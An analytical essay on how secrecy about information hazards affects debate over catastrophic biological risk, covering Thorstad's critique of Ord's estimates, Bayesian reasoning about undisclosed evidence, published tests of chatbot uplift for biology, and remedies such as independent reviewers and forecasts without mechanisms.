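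Several leading effective altruists have put the chance of an *existential catastrophe* from biology by 2100 at between 1 and 3.3 per cent. The term covers human extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that these estimates are too high. He looks closely at one from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance from engineered pandemics alone at 1 in 30.

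Thorstad examines each argument in Ord's chapter. He finds laboratory accidents, past weapons programmes and the spread of cheap biotechnology, all of which sceptics already accept, but no step that leads from these facts to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. For comparison, he cites a thousand-page study that the US government commissioned in 2014 on risky research. The worst outcome it modelled was 80 million deaths, about 1 per cent of the world's population.

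Some of the reasons for concern aren't public. Thorstad writes that he struggled to get effective altruists to tell him what the threat was supposed to be, and that senior people cited information hazards when he asked. He says they also turned down his suggestion that they take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA, which could have assessed them independently.

This is a good reason not to treat Ord's figure of 1 in 30 as established. It is weaker evidence that the true figure is low, because anyone who withholds the most dangerous details will publish a weaker case than the one they have. Thorstad also puts a heavy burden of proof on Ord because, he says, most experts are deeply sceptical. In his series, he supports this claim with the work of a few groups of researchers, not with a survey.

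It is possible to calculate roughly how far an outsider should move towards a claim that rests on secret reasons. Suppose he starts with a 10 per cent chance that the high estimates are right. If they are right, there is a 90 per cent chance that insiders will say they have good secret reasons. If they are wrong, there is still a 45 per cent chance, because people can be sincerely mistaken. By Bayes' theorem, after he hears the insiders say it, the outsider's chance that the estimates are right should be:

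**(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45) = about 18%**

An outsider who hasn't seen the withheld reasons should take the insiders somewhat more seriously but still think they are probably wrong. The insiders, who have seen the reasons, may be just as justified in their confidence. More debate won't settle the disagreement unless someone shows the outsider something new.

### Whether the defences depend on the secret

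The best reply to Thorstad is that people can choose good defences without knowing the withheld details. A member of the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues this in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*. Any disease that kills people has to get into their bodies, and there are only a few ways in. Respirators, air filters and other physical barriers can block these routes whatever the disease is. The author considers it "fundamentally doomed" to list possible threats and prepare for each one, because a determined adversary can switch to something that isn't on the list.

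Outsiders can check much of this reasoning. The author used to think that surviving the worst threats might take something like spacesuits and airlocks, but after more calculations now thinks existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household. An engineer could test that without seeing a threat model. But the author also mentions examples they "won't describe publicly", so readers have to take part of the argument on trust.

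The reply also helps more with choosing between defences than with deciding how much to spend on them. A government has to weigh biological risks against other dangers, so it needs some idea of how likely a catastrophe is. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that merely thinking about the likelihood of extinction from biology is already hazardous. A commenter replied that few people outside the movement would dismiss a danger because it fell short of extinction. If that is right, most governments could decide how much to spend without settling the argument between Thorstad and Ord.

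Undisclosed reasons can also turn out to be good, as they seem to have been with mirror bacteria. A sceptic who had asked the scientists involved for details a few months before they published might have been refused, as Thorstad was. We can't tell from this one case how often secret reasons would survive scrutiny, because people are more likely to disclose reasons that hold up.

Sceptics can also find it hard to make their case in public, because rebutting a high risk estimate can take the same details as defending it. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* suggests that some near-extinction catastrophes would spare people in shelters and similar places, and that this could affect how much priority biological risks deserve. It adds that this is hard to discuss openly because many specialists consider the subject too dangerous.

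### Tests of chatbots with missing details

A claim is also hard to check when researchers publish a result without their methods. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence that AI increases biological risk, a concern already shaping policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union. It listed four published tests of whether chatbots help people find information or plan an attack.

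In the first study, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots, but the researchers didn't compare them with people who had only the internet. RAND then ran a randomised test with 45 people, and OpenAI ran one with 100, half of them biologists with PhDs. Neither found that chatbots gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but not how many testers took part, what expertise they had or whether the difference was significant. RAND didn't specify which models it tested.

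Knowing the number of testers wouldn't help an attacker, and Peppin and colleagues don't say why Anthropic left it out. Readers need it because a small test can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a chatbot doubles people's success rate, from 10 per cent with the internet alone to 20 per cent. A test with 50 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. Readers can therefore conclude very little from a finding of "no significant difference" if they don't know the size of the test.

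Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models available in 2024 did not pose an immediate risk, and that access to information was only an early step towards an attack. Three of them worked for the AI developer Cohere or its research arm, and another worked for its competitor Mistral AI, so they had some stake in that conclusion. Their complaint about missing methods is more credible because anyone can check which numbers a study left out.

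Their conclusion now describes an earlier generation of models. In a later trial with models from mid-2025, novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks. Some had chatbots with the safety filters switched off, while others had only the internet. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* quotes the trial's finding that 5.2 per cent of the chatbot group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished the whole set, a difference that was not significant. The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source.

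The trial filled a gap Peppin and colleagues had identified, because it tested practical work instead of plans. But so few people finished that the comparison depends on a handful of them. In groups of 75, for instance, those rates would mean that about four people finished in one group and five in the other.

Anthropic has since said that its newer models may significantly help relevant attackers, but public laboratory trials haven't kept up with the models. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, it is hard to identify the barriers to an attack and even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

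Outsiders know even less about specialised AI tools for biology. John Halstead wrote in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that there were still no published assessments of their risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published the post as his own view. He expected much of the work to remain "unpublished or highly redacted", and for the same reason did not describe how someone might misuse the tools. RAND has since published an assessment, the Global Risk Index, but it made only the totals public and withheld the ratings of particular tools, so biologists can't check whether they agree with them.

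### Mistakes and repeated work

Halstead also suggested that governments regularly review the published literature on these tools and keep the results private, because even a review of public papers could draw attention to dangerous ones. If ten governments separately assessed the same 57 tools as RAND, they would carry out 570 assessments where 57 might have been enough.

Some repetition is useful, because two teams that compare their answers and find a difference have probably found a mistake. Secrecy also makes duplication hard to document, since groups that don't share results may never learn that they did the same work. One of the 11 biosecurity experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* says people independently rediscover ideas all the time.

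Another of these experts suspects that other people's threat models contain severe mistakes, but can't identify them because nobody shares enough information. This is only a suspicion, and readers can't question the expert, who is anonymous. Still, the reviewers of the classified US assessment thought that ordinary peer review would have exposed its problems sooner.

When arguments about risk are public, readers can check the disputed claims for themselves. Ord wrote that Aum Shinrikyo had sought to destroy humanity, and Thorstad replied that the research record shows otherwise. Thorstad also doubted that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include even one existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that the right comparison was with 10,000 natural pandemics, some of which might be much deadlier. A similar mistake in a private threat model might go unnoticed and influence spending for years.

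The dispute about Aum is also about what an attacker wanted, which seems much safer to study in public than which route would work. Attackers' intentions also matter a great deal. One expert told 80,000 Hours that disagreements about openness may come down to how likely malicious people are to try anything, but had no good numbers for this. Researchers won't produce those numbers if they avoid the whole subject because parts of it are hazardous.

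Secrecy can also leave the public aware of a threat but not of the obstacles to carrying it out. Another expert in the same collection thinks that a weapon somebody could supposedly build at home in two months would excite a dangerous person, while an honest account of the years of work, the expense and the likely arrest would put him off. This is an opinion, but it fits al-Zawahiri's interest in weapons he thought were simple to produce. Authors would have to describe the difficulties in general terms, because a detailed account of an obstacle can help someone get round it.

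### Newcomers and defenders without the details

One expert told 80,000 Hours that when they started in biosecurity, even defining the problem was surprisingly difficult because colleagues wouldn't describe it. The forum essay suggests that this has encouraged junior people to defer to senior ones without understanding their reasons. A researcher who commented on a draft complained of a "gospel" of approved projects. People kept asking this researcher whether they planned to work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light, which can disinfect air. Senior people also disagree about what counts as hazardous, and they can't easily explain where they draw the line without describing the information they consider hazardous.

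A commenter on the essay who recruits for effective altruism reported that biologists and engineers who might have been good at the work dismissed biological risk because nobody could show them a convincing threat model. If doubters leave and people willing to trust their seniors stay, the field loses those most likely to find its mistakes.

Bakerlee and Alexanian raise the objection that norms like theirs are awful for shared reasoning and answer, "Agreed, it's awful." They accept that caution constrains innovative thinking and makes coordination harder. This concession carries some weight because they are arguing for caution. They still think newcomers should hold back by default, but that the case is different for someone in a strong position to use the information to reduce risk. They don't explain in their guidance how a newcomer who can't discuss the threats gets into that position.

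The forum essay suggests a manual on information hazards, a hotline for people unsure what they can say, and a private online forum. These could at least spare newcomers worry about harmless subjects. In the comments, Alexanian noted that more cautious colleagues might consider even her guidance an attention hazard, because readers learn from it that there is dangerous information to find.

People who already do defensive work can lack details as well. Companies that make DNA to order must judge whether an order is dangerous, and they can ask the government for help. One expert in 80,000 Hours' collection says the government shares only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, so a company might accept an order that an official would have stopped. These companies have one of the best reasons to see the full list, though officials presumably fear that it would leak.

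### Policymakers who must take a conclusion on trust

Advocates face a similar problem when they ask a government for money. A mentor quoted in the forum essay says that advocates can't fully explain their biosecurity proposals, and that this makes outsiders suspicious and has already begun to cause a backlash.

The essay uses powered respirators as an example. Buying them for 80 million people, or 1 per cent of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at a low price of $500 each. They last about five years, so the stockpile would cost around $8 billion a year, excluding storage. According to the essay, justifying this expense would take a detailed account of threats that ordinary equipment couldn't stop.

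The missing account could change whether a minister buys the stockpile. Suppose the stockpile would prevent $10 trillion of losses in a catastrophe, which makes it worth buying if the chance of one is above 0.08 per cent a year. (The loss figure and the chances are invented.) If the public evidence supports a chance of only 0.05 per cent, a minister who sees nothing else will reasonably refuse. If the true chance is 0.2 per cent, as secret evidence indicates, the minister has turned down a purchase worth two and a half times its cost. But if the secret evidence is wrong and the public figure is right, a minister who trusts the secret evidence wastes $3 billion a year.

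A commenter on the essay recommends giving the least hazardous justification for any policy. Natural pandemics are enough to justify stockpiling basic protective equipment, and the risk of laboratory accidents could probably justify developing better equipment. This is good advice when a public reason is enough, because a minister can then approve the policy without being told the secret. It doesn't help when only the secret threat would justify the spending. An advocate who gives a public reason in place of the real one may also add to suspicion if anybody finds out.

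Policymakers can question the cost of protection much more easily than the threat. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* suggests that philanthropic budgets might be enough to protect tens of millions of people, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of $40 billion for 80 million people. A minister can ask both authors what kind of respirator they have in mind.

### Influence over money

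One expert told 80,000 Hours that a few people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of power in biosecurity. The expert likes most of them, but thinks they don't deserve that much trust on subjects outsiders can't check, because they make too many mistakes on the ones outsiders can check.

The forum essay makes a related complaint that Open Philanthropy's staff effectively controlled all efforts to build the effective altruism community in biosecurity, and had too little time to explain their judgements to people one to one. The author disclosed that a scholarship from Open Philanthropy paid for their research. This is a conflict of interest, but if anything it makes the criticism more credible.

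Lentzos (2019), in *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, raised the concern that a funder's money can steer a field, which can happen even without secrecy. Secrecy makes this influence harder to challenge, because applicants can't argue that a funder's priorities are wrong without knowing what those priorities are based on.

Funders withhold some details for reasons unrelated to information hazards. In a comment on the forum essay, a grantmaker at another funder, Effective Giving, attributed its lack of openness partly to limited time, relations with prospective donors and worries about publicity. Funders could therefore publish more about their criteria and conflicts of interest without revealing anything about catastrophe routes.

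### What reviewers with full access can restore

Thorstad suggests that a government agency assess the secret reasons. This is a version of a common remedy, in which independent reviewers see everything and publish only a verdict. The outsider in the earlier example gave the high estimates an 18 per cent chance of being right after hearing that there were secret reasons. If a reviewer endorses sound reasons 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 10 per cent of the time, an endorsement raises that chance to 67 per cent.

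The value of an endorsement as evidence depends on the reviewer's independence. If the institute chooses a friendly reviewer who would endorse unsound reasons 60 per cent of the time, the endorsement raises the chance that the reasons are sound only to 25 per cent. Readers therefore need to know who chose the reviewers, who paid them and whether they were free to publish a negative verdict.

Even excellent reviewers can't fully replace public criticism. A dozen reviewers who each have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a particular mistake will catch it about 72 per cent of the time. If 500 people read a published version and each has only a 1 per cent chance, at least one will notice it more than 99 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that readers notice mistakes independently, but people with the same training tend to miss the same things. One of the 80,000 Hours experts wants ethicists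 and public policy specialists to join researchers in these discussions, which might make shared oversights less likely.

A one-line verdict might be enough for a minister who only has to decide whether to act, but a newcomer would learn almost nothing from it about how to think about the problem. Reviewers could do somewhat better by giving their own range for the estimate and saying how far they disagreed, and they could do both without naming a route.

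Full access also carries a risk. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that it is very hard to judge who is trustworthy. They mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow despite passing the agency's checks.

### What forecasts without mechanisms can restore

Forecasters can publish the probability of a catastrophe without describing how it would happen. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which excluded pathogens from its main event, collected estimates from specialists and from *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

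A commenter on the forum essay used the results to compare two broad causes of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters thought the first was 13.5 per cent as likely as the second, while the specialists thought it was 1.82 times as likely. The two groups ranked the causes in opposite orders, and their ratios differ by a factor of about 13.

A policymaker can learn from this disagreement that the question is unsettled, which a single confident estimate would have hidden. The numbers don't show whether the specialists knew something important or had just spent more time thinking about one of the dangers. The commenter put the second danger at about one in a million over the next 100 years and thought both groups had greatly overestimated it. Readers can't tell who is right from the probabilities alone.

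Waiting won't soon show whether the estimates are right, either. Even if Ord's 1 in 30 is correct, the chance of no such catastrophe in the next ten years is above 99.5 per cent, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence against his estimate. Forecasters who see only public evidence also can't properly account for what they haven't seen. Giving them the secret evidence would help, but they would then need the same vetting as reviewers.

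A forecast can be unsafe even if it leaves out the mechanisms. If forecasters publish a chance of success for each of the invented routes A to E, they also reveal the ranking. Publishing only the 4 per cent average avoids this, but while the average can help a government set a total budget, it can't help it decide which route to defend.

Forecasters can also estimate how much a defence would help. A broad measure that halves every route's chance of success lowers the average from 4 to 2 per cent, and publishing both figures doesn't reveal how the routes rank. But suppose each route has its own defence, which cuts that route's chance of success to a fifth of what it was. A defence on A then lowers the average to 2.4 per cent, one on B to 3.36, one on C to 3.52, one on D to 3.68 and one on E to 3.84. Anyone who reads those five forecasts can reconstruct the whole ranking, so forecasters would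 have to give them to officials privately.
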